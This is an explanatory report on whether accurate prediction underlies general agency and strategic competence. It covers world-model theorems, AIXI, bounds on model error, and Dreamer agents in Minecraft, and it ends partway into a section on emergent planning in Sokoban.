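# Is prediction the core skill behind general agency, and what follows for AI safety?

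## What the claim says and what would count against it

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People and companies are agents, and AI systems that browse the web, write code and carry out long projects increasingly are too. Agents differ a great deal in how much they get done, and researchers disagree about why. One answer is that the difference comes mostly from prediction. On this view, a good general or chief executive is better than other people at foreseeing where each possible move would lead, and the rest of the job is comparatively easy. *Intelligence as Accurate Prediction* (Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2022) defends a broad form of this idea, arguing that the ability to produce accurate predictions approximates intelligence. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025)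 refines it into an account of how living things keep control of changing surroundings with limited information.

Strategic competence, the ability to reach varied goals over long periods in a world with other agents, is the important quality for AI safety. The prediction thesis is the view that strategic competence depends largely on how well an agent predicts. If this is true, an AI system that forecasts well has most of what it needs to run a company or win a conflict, and testing its forecasts would tell us much about how dangerous it could be. If the thesis is false, such a system may be much less capable than its forecasts suggest, at least until someone adds the abilities it lacks.

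Nobody seriously disputes that prediction and intelligence go together in ordinary life. The dispute is over how much of competence this link explains. Even a sceptic such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts, in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), that smarter people tend to predict better. He doubts only that the link extends to every possible intelligence.

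### Four parts of an agent

Testing the thesis requires separating prediction from everything else an agent does. A useful split has four parts: the agent's beliefs about what actions lead to, its goals, how it generates options, and the decision rule that uses these to choose an action.

Beliefs and goals are the easiest pair to tell apart. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. The drone's goal determines whether it delivers a pizza or a bomb. But a drone with a harmless goal can still be unsafe if its beliefs are wrong. If its map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will leave the pizza in traffic.

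Options get less attention, partly because participants in laboratory studies of choice usually receive a list of them. Someone who has just missed a train has no list and must come up with ways to spend the next hour. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. An option therefore differs from a goal or a plan. A person who wants to lose weight may consider exercise, a diet or surgery before committing to any of them.

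The decision rule matters because people do not always act on what they know. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence is predictive ability, the two are equally intelligent, even though one gets wet. In general, a person might get wet for several reasons. They may have expected sunshine, which is an error of belief. They may not mind the rain, in which case nothing has gone wrong. They may not have thought of the umbrella. Or they may expect rain, want to stay dry, think of the umbrella and still leave without it. This last case is a belief-action gap, meaning value lost because an agent's action is not the best one by the agent's own beliefs. Better weather forecasts would help only the person who expected sunshine.

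A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict what follows from an action in a given situation. The term "world model" has no settled meaning in the technical literature. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and even policies that model the world only implicitly. This report defines it by function, as *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* (If Anyone Builds It) does with the word "engine". Rocket engines and hamster muscles have very little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Planning means comparing the predicted results of several courses of action before choosing one, and an agent can have a policy without ever planning. The horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, an agent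 must predict or plan.

Textbook theories of rational choice make two of the four parts disappear. In the version Levine sets out, the world model gives a probability to every possible course of events τ under each policy π, a utility function u scores each course of events, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest expected score:

π* = argmax E[u(τ)], taken over all policies π.

An ideal agent considers every possible policy and always picks the one it predicts will do best. If two such agents share a goal and a situation, one can do better than the other only by predicting better, so the thesis that prediction is the core skill behind agency holds for them by construction. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback, since the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially. The thesis is a real question only for agents that cannot consider every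 possibility, and that includes all actual agents.

### Three versions of the thesis

The necessity version is that no agent achieves strategic competence without good predictions. Chen argues that an agent with no idea what its actions will do is in effect acting at random. The obvious objection is the look-up table, which stores a response for every situation and predicts nothing when it runs. The forum essay *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* puts such tables at one end of a spectrum and agents that model their environment and adapt to it at the other. A table can do very well as long as the world stays as its builder expected. So can a thermostat, but in Levine's example, if someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room it should warm.

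These cases show that narrow competence does not need a world model. They do not refute the necessity version, because strategic competence involves varied goals and changing circumstances. A counterexample would be an agent that keeps reaching new goals over long horizons after someone has altered its surroundings, even though neither its behaviour nor its internal workings contain usable information about the consequences of its actions. Proofs such as those in *General agents need world models* bear on whether such an agent can exist.

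The sufficiency version is best read as the claim that an agent which already has goals and some means of acting will become competent once its predictions are accurate, without needing anything else that is hard to obtain. Taken literally, the claim that accurate predictions are enough is false, since a weather-forecasting system predicts but does nothing. The evidence against the fairer reading would be agents whose forecasts hold up under testing but who still choose badly by the standard of their own goals, or who keep overlooking good options. These failures would have to be persistent and serious, because the word "largely" in the thesis allows for occasional small mistakes. Chen has already given up on sufficiency, and defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately together with the ability to benefit from the prediction.

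According to the variation version, agents differ in competence mostly because they differ in how well they predict. This can be false even if the necessity version is true. Every chess player needs to know the rules, for example, but knowing them doesn't explain why one grandmaster is better than another. Testing the variation version requires measuring both forecasting skill and results in the same agents. If forecasting skill accounted for only a small share of the variation in results, that would count against it. Stronger evidence against it would be an experiment in which improving the forecasts of randomly chosen agents barely changed their results.

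This version is hard to test cleanly for two reasons. First, competence also depends on equipment. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, another forum essay, gives the example of an agent that loses its legs and can then achieve fewer goals, although its thinking is unchanged. More money for a company or a faster processor for a computer can likewise raise competence without improving the thinking, so a fair comparison has to hold resources constant. Second, the answer depends on who is in the sample. If all the firms in an industry buy the same market forecast, forecasting will explain none of the differences between them, even if each would go bankrupt without it.

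### How much counts as prediction

Much of the disagreement arises because writers use "prediction" to cover different amounts of what an agent does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which makes prediction one of several skills. Means-ends reasoning, which looks for ways to reach a goal, plausibly includes much of option generation. This definition excludes goals. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and he draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act.

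Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, as *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises it, makes a similar distinction. It lists making and executing plans as one property of a dangerous system, and basing those plans on accurate models as another.

Kaj Sotala, who has studied how far AI could surpass human ability, uses the word "prediction" very broadly. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and restates it as the ability to learn, from little data, to predict which actions best further one's goals. Sotala assumes that this also describes human expertise, and divides expertise into pattern recognition, which lets an expert see a situation as a familiar type, and mental simulation, which lets the expert work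 out what would happen in an unfamiliar one.

Sotala's main illustration comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant and crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for such a small fire, and it was oddly quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left, because the real fire was in a basement the lieutenant didn't know existed. The lieutenant pulled back to regroup because several expectations had failed, not because of a forecast that the floor would collapse. On the model of expertise that Sotala adopts, recognising a situation brings with it the goals that make sense, the cues to watch, what to expect next and the usual ways of responding. These four parts therefore occur together in a practised expert, and it is doubtful that they could be separated.

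Sotala's wording makes the claim that prediction is sufficient for general agency true almost by definition, so no experiment could count against it. If an agent can predict which action best furthers its goals, it has already found that action and compared it with the others, and only has to carry it out. For the thesis to be testable, "prediction" has to mean only forecasting what will follow from an action, or from events outside the agent's control, once somebody has posed the question.

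### What a forecast is worth

The Brier score is a standard measure of prediction in this narrow sense. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. One forecaster whom Sotala describes gave an 80% chance that Saudi Arabia would not support oil production cuts in November 2014. It did not support them, so the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it had, the score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some studies use a version that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles every figure. On that scale, according to Sotala, the best forecasters in a large tournament averaged 0.25 in its first year, which equals 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1. A reader who confused the two scales would think these forecasters did no better than someone who always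 answers 50%.

A Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy but not its usefulness. Suppose a product costs a firm 40 to launch and returns 100 if demand is high and 0 if demand is low, with even odds. If the firm launches without a forecast, it makes 60 half the time and loses 40 the other half, for an average profit of 10. With a perfect forecast, it launches only when demand will be high and averages 30, so the forecast is worth 20.

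If a launch instead returns 50 when demand is low, it makes a profit of at least 10 whatever happens. The firm should then always launch, so the forecast is worth nothing, even though it is as accurate as before. Only the payoffs have changed, and economists classify knowledge of payoffs as judgement, which they distinguish from prediction.

Imperfect forecasts behave less smoothly than one might expect. The table is for a forecaster who is equally reliable about high and low demand and honestly states that reliability as a probability.

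| How often the forecast is right | Brier score | Worth if low demand returns 0 | Worth if low demand returns 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 10 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A forecaster who is right 60% of the time scores better than a coin but adds no value. When this forecaster says "low", demand still has a 40% chance of being high, so the launch returns 40 on average, exactly its cost, and the firm has no reason to change its decision. Between 60% and 100%, each extra percentage point of reliability is worth half a unit.

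So far the firm has had two options, to launch or to stay out. Suppose someone proposes a pilot in one town, which costs 5 and reveals what demand will be. The firm can then launch only if the pilot shows good demand, and this plan averages 25 instead of 10. The firm was already correct to believe the odds were even, but it hadn't thought of a pilot, and no forecast about launching or staying out would have contained that idea.

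A defender of the thesis can answer that the pilot only provides a prediction, so a firm with perfect foresight would not need it. That is right for this pilot, but suppose that sales in the test town leave a profit of 10 after all costs, whatever demand is elsewhere. Then even the firm with perfect foresight gains 10 by thinking of the pilot, and goes from 30 to 40. The defender might also say that a good enough predictor could go through every conceivable action and foresee the result of each. This again assumes the textbook agent, which has its options without having to look for them. Any other agent has to work out which actions to examine. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) observe in *Option generation in decision making* that a narrow view of the problem may keep promising options from being evaluated at all.

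Economists have studied a related gap, in which the decision-maker overlooks a possible event, such as a rival's launch in the same week. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2016) shows that the value of becoming aware of such events can be measured, and that the larger it is, the smaller the value of ordinary information. The result does not carry over directly to overlooked actions, but it does establish that noticing a possibility has a value separate from that of forecasting it.

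### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on the thesis comes from several fields, and most findings bear on only one version of it. Mathematical proofs can establish necessity by showing that any agent meeting a certain standard must have a world model, though only for the idealised tasks they assume. Experiments that train artificial agents with and without an explicit world model can show whether building one in helps, and whether a more accurate model produces better actions. Language models allow an unusually direct test of sufficiency, because researchers can elicit a model's predictions and then observe its actions. Studies of brains and behaviour can show whether people and animals use the same mechanisms to predict and to choose.

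The best evidence on the variation version comes from data on firms and managers, where both forecasts and profits are recorded, although managers who forecast well may also be better in other ways. AI forecasters offer another check, because their accuracy is scored and we can test whether the more accurate ones achieve more. Research on how far ahead anyone can forecast also limits what any version of the thesis can explain. If nobody can foresee events beyond a certain horizon, then foresight of those events cannot be why some agents succeed at longer horizons.

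## What the mathematics proves about competent agents

The best support for the necessity version of the thesis is a theorem about simple artificial worlds. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must carry an accurate model of its world in its policy. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more accurate because the proof does not show that the agent uses the model.

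The world in the theorem has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent picks one of a finite list of actions. For every state and action, there is a fixed probability P of ending up in each possible next state. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A list of all these transition probabilities is a complete model of this world, because anyone with the list can calculate the likely results of any course of action.

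A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to complete in order, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer, and the better choice depends on how likely each plan is to work.

The theorem also needs a measure of competence. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best possible agent in the same task, and Richens and colleagues measure it with a version called the failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 45% of the time, and one with δ = 0.9 at least 5%. The theorem assumes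 nothing about the agent's design or training, except that it sees its whole environment and never chooses at random.

### How choices reveal probabilities

A robot stands in front of a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. It will push the door ten times, returning to the same spot after each push. The robot can achieve its goal in two ways. It can first press a red button, in which case the door must open at most k times, or first press a blue button, in which case the door must open more than k times. Nothing the robot does changes how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which button to press.

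If k is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of more than two is 62%, so a perfect agent presses blue. If k is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it presses red. The extraction algorithm raises k until the agent switches from blue to red, subtracts a half from that k, and divides the result by the number of pushes. Here the estimate is (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25, close to the true 0.3. More pushes would give a finer estimate.

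An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two alternatives are almost equally good. Pressing red when k is 2 would cut the robot's chance of success from 62% to 38%, a loss of more than a third. That loss is too large for an agent with δ = 0.1, but an agent with δ = 0.4 could make the mistake, and the estimate would then drop to 0.15.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces a full world model. If P̂ is the estimate, its error satisfies

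|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. A depth of 101 corresponds to fifty attempts, since each attempt takes two sub-goals. At δ = 0.9 the bound is about 0.22. So an agent must have some information about P even if its chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible, provided it reaches that tenth on every goal of that depth.

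The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the error can reach 0.015, more than the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible, even though such events can bankrupt a company.

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that care only about the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limit on what the transition probabilities might be, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target. If one of two actions works 20% of the time, the agent will choose the other whether that one works 90% of the time or 30%. A ranking of actions is still knowledge about consequences, but it is much less than the fuller world model that longer goals require.

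Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and then queried them using a simplified algorithm. With queries up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them.

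That is encouraging for anyone who wants to audit real systems with the method, but it is weak evidence that competent agents must have a world model. The agents in the experiment were model-based, meaning trained with an explicit world model, so the questions recovered a model that the researchers had put there. The experiment did not test whether a model-free agent, trained without an explicit world model, learns one anyway.

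### What the theorem demands of an agent

In this setting, the theorem applies even to a look-up table, provided the table covers every goal as well as every situation and performs well enough. An outsider can recover the world's probabilities from its entries, so the table contains a world model and is not a counterexample to the claim that one is necessary. A world with 20 states and 5 actions, for example, has 2,000 transition probabilities. With fifty attempts per goal and a search that halves the range each time, about six queries to the table are enough to estimate each probability.

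The table also shows how little we can infer from the theorem about an agent's inner workings, since a table never plans. Richens and colleagues accept that they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Other researchers have found signs of planning inside some model-free agents, but the theorem does not predict this.

The more serious worry is about the goals the theorem uses. One example is to press a red button and then have a door open at most three times in ten, which has no practical use. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that this class of goals feels unnatural. The goals are also very close to forecasting questions, because pressing the button is a bet on how often the door will open. An agent competent at all of them can bet well on every transition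 in its world, so it is not surprising that it knows the odds. The theorem would not apply to a manager who ran a company brilliantly but handled such bets badly.

Harwood and colleagues therefore ask how much an agent must know if it is perfect at one ordinary task, in which each state carries a reward and the agent maximises the total over time. They prove that an agent that starts out ignorant of the world and learns the best policy gains exactly S log₂ A bits of information about it, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Perfection at a single task therefore requires only a small part of a world model. For 20 states and 5 actions, the agent gains about 46 bits, whereas a full world model consists of 1,900 independent probabilities.

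*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also proves a limit on how general a real agent can be. An imperfect agent that chooses actions using only its current state and goal cannot keep to any fixed failure rate on goals of unlimited depth, because small losses add up. An agent that does 1% worse than the best agent on each sub-goal has 37% of the best agent's chance of success after 100 sub-goals, and less than 1% after 500. The bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks towards zero as depth grows, but such an agent stops meeting the bound's conditions at some depth, so its bound cannot shrink all the way to zero.

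Lu and colleagues conclude that both the competence of real agents and the accuracy of their models are patchy. In one experiment, an agent with limited experience had to navigate a maze with 625 states. The researchers first used its choices to test which parts of the maze it modelled accurately. When they put a key and a door in parts that passed, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly ideal route, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper in parts that failed. So a competent agent needs accurate predictions about whatever its goals depend on, but it can be badly wrong about the rest.

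### Random choices and hidden information

Most real agents cannot see everything that matters, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent with no knowledge can always get at least half the best possible chance of success by tossing a coin to pick a button. The bound also loosens, rising from 0.075 to about 0.12 for even odds, fifty attempts and δ = 0.1.

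For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes shows that simpler questions are enough, such as whether three successes in a row are more likely than five failures in a row. This partly answers the complaint about unnatural goals, although the questions are still bets.

The extension to hidden states looks paradoxical because it holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so once the agent has pressed a button, it can wander at random and still do as well as any other agent. It only has to know which button to press. The goals also refer to the true states of the world, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell.

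This result no longer holds if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. When every state looks the same, the best policy does not depend on the true probabilities, so an optimal agent need not know them. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. These exceptions matter in practice because deadlines are normal in business and war, as are goals that people can judge only by what they observe.

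*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids the problem by asking agents to predict future observations instead of hidden states. In each test, the agent bets on whether a series of actions would lead to a given observation. Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average, while Richens and colleagues require a limit on the failure rate to hold for every goal. To keep its average regret low, the agent must usually bet on the likelier side when the odds are clearly uneven. For example, if every bet concerns an event with a 75% chance, an average regret of 2% means the agent bets on the wrong side 3% of the time.

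Even a perfect record on such bets may not reveal the probabilities. Nayebi constructs two worlds in which the probabilities differ but the best bet is always the same, just as a 60% chance and a 90% chance both call for a bet on "yes". To recover the probabilities, an examiner has to offer lotteries with known odds as an alternative and find the odds at which the agent switches to the lottery. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that never chooses wrongly, the typical error is at most 0.05.

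Nayebi also proves that competent agents need memory. If two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, an agent that cannot tell them apart must get one of them wrong. In all these results, the only distinctions an agent has to track are those that affect its success.

### Why older theorems prove less

The idea that competent agents must model their world is much older than these proofs. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and colleagues argue that the proof establishes much less than the title suggests. It shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its surroundings as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, without randomising. Conant and Ashby count this fixed set of responses as the model.

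However, the response could be the same in every state. A heater left on permanently would count as a model of a room that needs constant heat. Nayebi rules out such cases by requiring that the evaluation include confident bets in both directions, so an agent that always answers "yes" does badly.

Theorems about rational choice have a different weakness. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose choices follow certain rules of consistency acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. But those beliefs can be false, because a person can be consistent and still be wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues assume that an agent is successful rather than consistent, so their result concerns how the world actually works.

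In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its world if it adapts to a sufficiently wide range of changes made to its surroundings. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition. An agent that can keep getting what it wants despite disturbances must know what directly affects the outcome, what affects those things, and so on back through the causes.

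Adapting to changes requires more knowledge than reaching new goals does. Suppose a machine's warning light is on exactly when its motor is hot. An agent can learn how its actions affect both, and reach any goal involving them, without knowing whether the heat turns on the light or the light heats the motor. To adapt when someone removes the bulb, the agent needs to know which causes which. Richens and colleagues show that the 2025 theorem does not guarantee this knowledge. Together, the two theorems make it hard to imagine a counterexample to the necessity version, at least in worlds as simple as those the theorems cover.

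### From perfect prediction to perfect action

Harwood and colleagues also state the basic argument for sufficiency. It relies on an agent that, like the textbook one described earlier, has unlimited computation and a perfect world model from the start. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed around 2000, instead has to learn its model from experience.

AIXI combines ideal prediction with exhaustive search. It predicts by considering every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discarding those that conflict with what has happened so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. It then searches every possible sequence of future actions and responses up to its horizon and takes the action with the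 highest expected total reward. By construction, no agent earns a higher average total reward across all these programs, weighted in this way.

AIXI is the purest form of the sufficiency version, since it has only a supply of rewards, a predictor and a search procedure. It is impossible to build, because no computer can check infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running. Hutter described a reduced AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but its work before each action still doubles with each bit added to the length limit.

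AIXI can also fail in a way that more computing power would not fix. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that its behaviour depends heavily on how it weights the programs at the start. With an unlucky weighting, AIXI expects any departure from some fixed routine to end all rewards permanently. It keeps to the routine, its forecasts about the routine come true, and it never discovers that its other beliefs are wrong. An agent can therefore have an excellent forecasting record and still act badly. Prediction is sufficient only if it is also accurate about what would happen if the agent took actions it never takes, and a record of past forecasts does not test that.

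Even with a perfect model, search can take too much computation. An agent with 5 actions and a horizon of 20 steps has about 95 trillion action sequences to compare. In a small world, the agent can instead start at the last step and work backwards, storing the best action for each state. For 20 states, this takes about 40,000 calculations. But this method requires going through every state, and a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 states. The theorems don't guarantee that an agent with a good model of such a world can find a good plan in it.

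### What an imperfect model costs

Real agents plan with models that are partly wrong. The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh around 2000, limits how much these errors can hurt their performance. Let Δ be the model's largest possible error in the probability of any set of next states. Lu and colleagues prove the central part of the lemma, that each time step adds at most Δ to the error, so after n steps the model's probability for any outcome is wrong by at most nΔ.

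Suppose the agent can earn up to 1 unit of reward per step, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps for a discount of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. The model misjudges the expected reward at step t by at most tΔ. Adding up these errors with their discounts gives γΔ/(1 − γ)². An agent that plans with this model may overrate the plan it chooses and also underrate the best one, so its total loss is at most

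2γΔ / (1 − γ)².

| Discount | Effective horizon | Most reward possible | Largest loss if Δ = 0.001 | Largest loss if Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 19.8 | 198 |

The bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Making the horizon ten times as long multiplies the largest possible loss by 110, partly because there is more reward to lose. For Δ = 0.001, the bound rises from 1.8% to 19.8% of the maximum possible reward. For Δ = 0.01 and the longer horizon, the bound exceeds all the reward available, so it gives no guarantee.

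These figures are worst cases. Many errors do no harm because they don't affect any decision. For example, a demand forecaster's errors don't matter if the firm should launch its product whatever the demand. But the lemma shows why a model that is good enough for short plans may be useless for long ones.

It also shows that the model an agent provably needs to be competent is not accurate enough to guarantee competence. To guarantee that errors in the model lower a 100-step plan's chance of success by no more than 10 percentage points, Δ must be at most 0.0005. For an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 101, the theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees a model accurate only to about 0.075 for outcomes with even odds, which is 150 times coarser. The agent's model may well be more accurate than its choices reveal, and the worst case may be rare.

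### Skills outside the theorems

All these results supply the agent's goals. They also give it a fixed list of actions, so they don't show whether it would think of a good option itself. Richens and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the odds never change and that the agent can always get back to where it was. A strategically competent agent has to deal with rivals who learn from its behaviour, which breaks the first assumption, and with the risk of bankruptcy, which breaks the second.

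Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model, and possibly much harder. They also point out that an agent could learn a good model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. The theorems therefore don't show that prediction is the main bottleneck, or how much of the difficulty lies elsewhere.

The mathematics therefore gives little support to the variation version. The theorems rule out broadly competent agents with poor models, but they allow large differences in competence between agents whose models are equally good. If two chess programs both model perfectly how each move changes the board, the one that searches further ahead will usually win.

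## Experiments with agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number such as the points it scored in a game. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. The value of a situation is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that point on. A model-free agent learns only from what happens to it, while a model-based agent can also use its world model to practise or to look ahead before it acts. Researchers can test how much the predictor contributes by changing it and leaving the rest of the agent the same.

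### Practising inside a predictor

Some of the best evidence for the prediction thesis comes from Minecraft, a video game in which the player starts with nothing in a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, the player has to chop wood, make tools from wood, then stone, then iron, and dig deep underground. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built an agent called Dreamer 4 that obtained diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with both the video and the players' actions.

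In the first of three training phases, Dreamer 4 learned to predict video. One neural network learned to compress each frame into a short code, and another learned to predict the next frame's code from the earlier frames and the player's actions. When someone presses a key, the trained model generates what the screen would show next.

In the second phase, the researchers added two small output networks called heads. The policy head learned to copy human players' actions on a given task, such as mining iron ore. The reward head learned to recognise when a task was complete. The researchers let the predicted video depend on the agent's actions but not directly on its task. Otherwise the model might learn that people who set out to mine iron usually find some, and predict success whatever the agent did.

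In the third phase, the agent practised inside the world model. Each practice run began at a moment from a recorded game. The policy head chose the actions, the world model generated the consequences and the reward head scored them. Another head estimated the value of what would happen after the run ended. The training algorithm made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if worse. It also penalised the policy for moving too far from what it had learned by copying people.

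Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in the real game, in 1,000 one-hour episodes. They compared it with agents that only imitated human players. One learned from scratch, one started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one was Dreamer 4 without the third phase.

| Item obtained | Imitation from scratch | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
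| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

The imitators differ mainly in what their networks had learned beforehand. Learning to predict Minecraft video raised the success rate for getting an iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, and it helped more than Gemma 3's much broader training. Part of the gain over the agent that started from scratch may come from extra data, because the world model learned from all the recordings, while that agent saw only the parts relevant to its tasks.

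Practice inside the model raised the rate further, from 16.9% to 29.0%, and cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to 13. During practice the agent could try actions that no recorded player had taken at that moment, so this improvement depended on the model's predictions of what such actions would lead to.

The model learned mostly from video without recorded actions. When its training data included the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it still gained 85% to 100% as much accuracy, depending on the measure, as it did with the actions for every hour. An agent may therefore be able to learn most of what it knows about a world from video alone, and need only a little experience of what its own actions do.

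The model's predictions were imperfect, and Hafner and colleagues call it "far from a full clone of the game". Its memory covers less than ten seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Still, people who tried 16 tasks inside the model completed 14, compared with 5 in the best rival model. The agent obtained only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes.

### Where the strategy came from

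During the test, Dreamer 4 followed a list of 25 instructions that the researchers had written, beginning with mining ten logs and making planks, rather than working out for itself how to get a diamond. Its own foresight was much shorter, because in training each reward counted for 0.3% less with every frame of delay. That gives an effective horizon of about 333 frames, or 17 seconds, so a diamond 20 minutes away would have counted for practically nothing.

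Without instructions, the same world model with the same imitation training produced an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 16.9% with them. Some of that gap arises because an agent without instructions isn't directed to make a pickaxe. But the instructions also supply most of the strategy, namely which intermediate goals to pursue and in what order. Hafner and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of such goals to future work. Dreamer 4 therefore supports the sufficiency version only for tasks that take seconds, and provides little evidence about a plan that takes twenty minutes.

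In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained its predecessor, Dreamer 3, in Minecraft itself, without such a list or any human recordings. Every copy they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. However, Dreamer 3 had simpler controls and earned rewards for the items on the way to a diamond, so it too was partly guided toward the goal.

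Dreamer 3 consists of a world model, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from 16-step sequences that the world model predicts. During play, the actor picks each action directly, without looking ahead, so prediction only helps during training.

Hafner and colleagues tested what this benefit depends on in an experiment with 14 tasks. Dreamer 3's internal model of the world normally learns from its errors in reconstructing what the agent observes and in predicting rewards and values. The researchers blocked learning from one kind of error at a time and found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing observations, which is not tied to any particular goal. This fits the thesis well, because the agent gained knowledge useful for acting by learning what the world is like. It does not show that such knowledge is enough, since the actor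 and critic kept learning from rewards in both cases.

The comparison with model-free agents also favours prediction. Dreamer 3, using the same settings on more than 150 tasks, outperformed PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, in all eight groups of tasks. In a set of three-dimensional mazes, it did better than model-free agents that had ten times as much experience. On one set of games with randomised levels, however, it only equalled a model-free algorithm that other researchers had tuned for those games. An agent with a built-in world model needs much less experience, but a high score doesn't always require such a model.

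### Planning that nobody built in

A model-free agent might do well because it has learned a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that a broadly competent agent must contain a world model, but not that the agent uses it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent in the study had learned from 250 million moves, with no built-in world model or search procedure. Its network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

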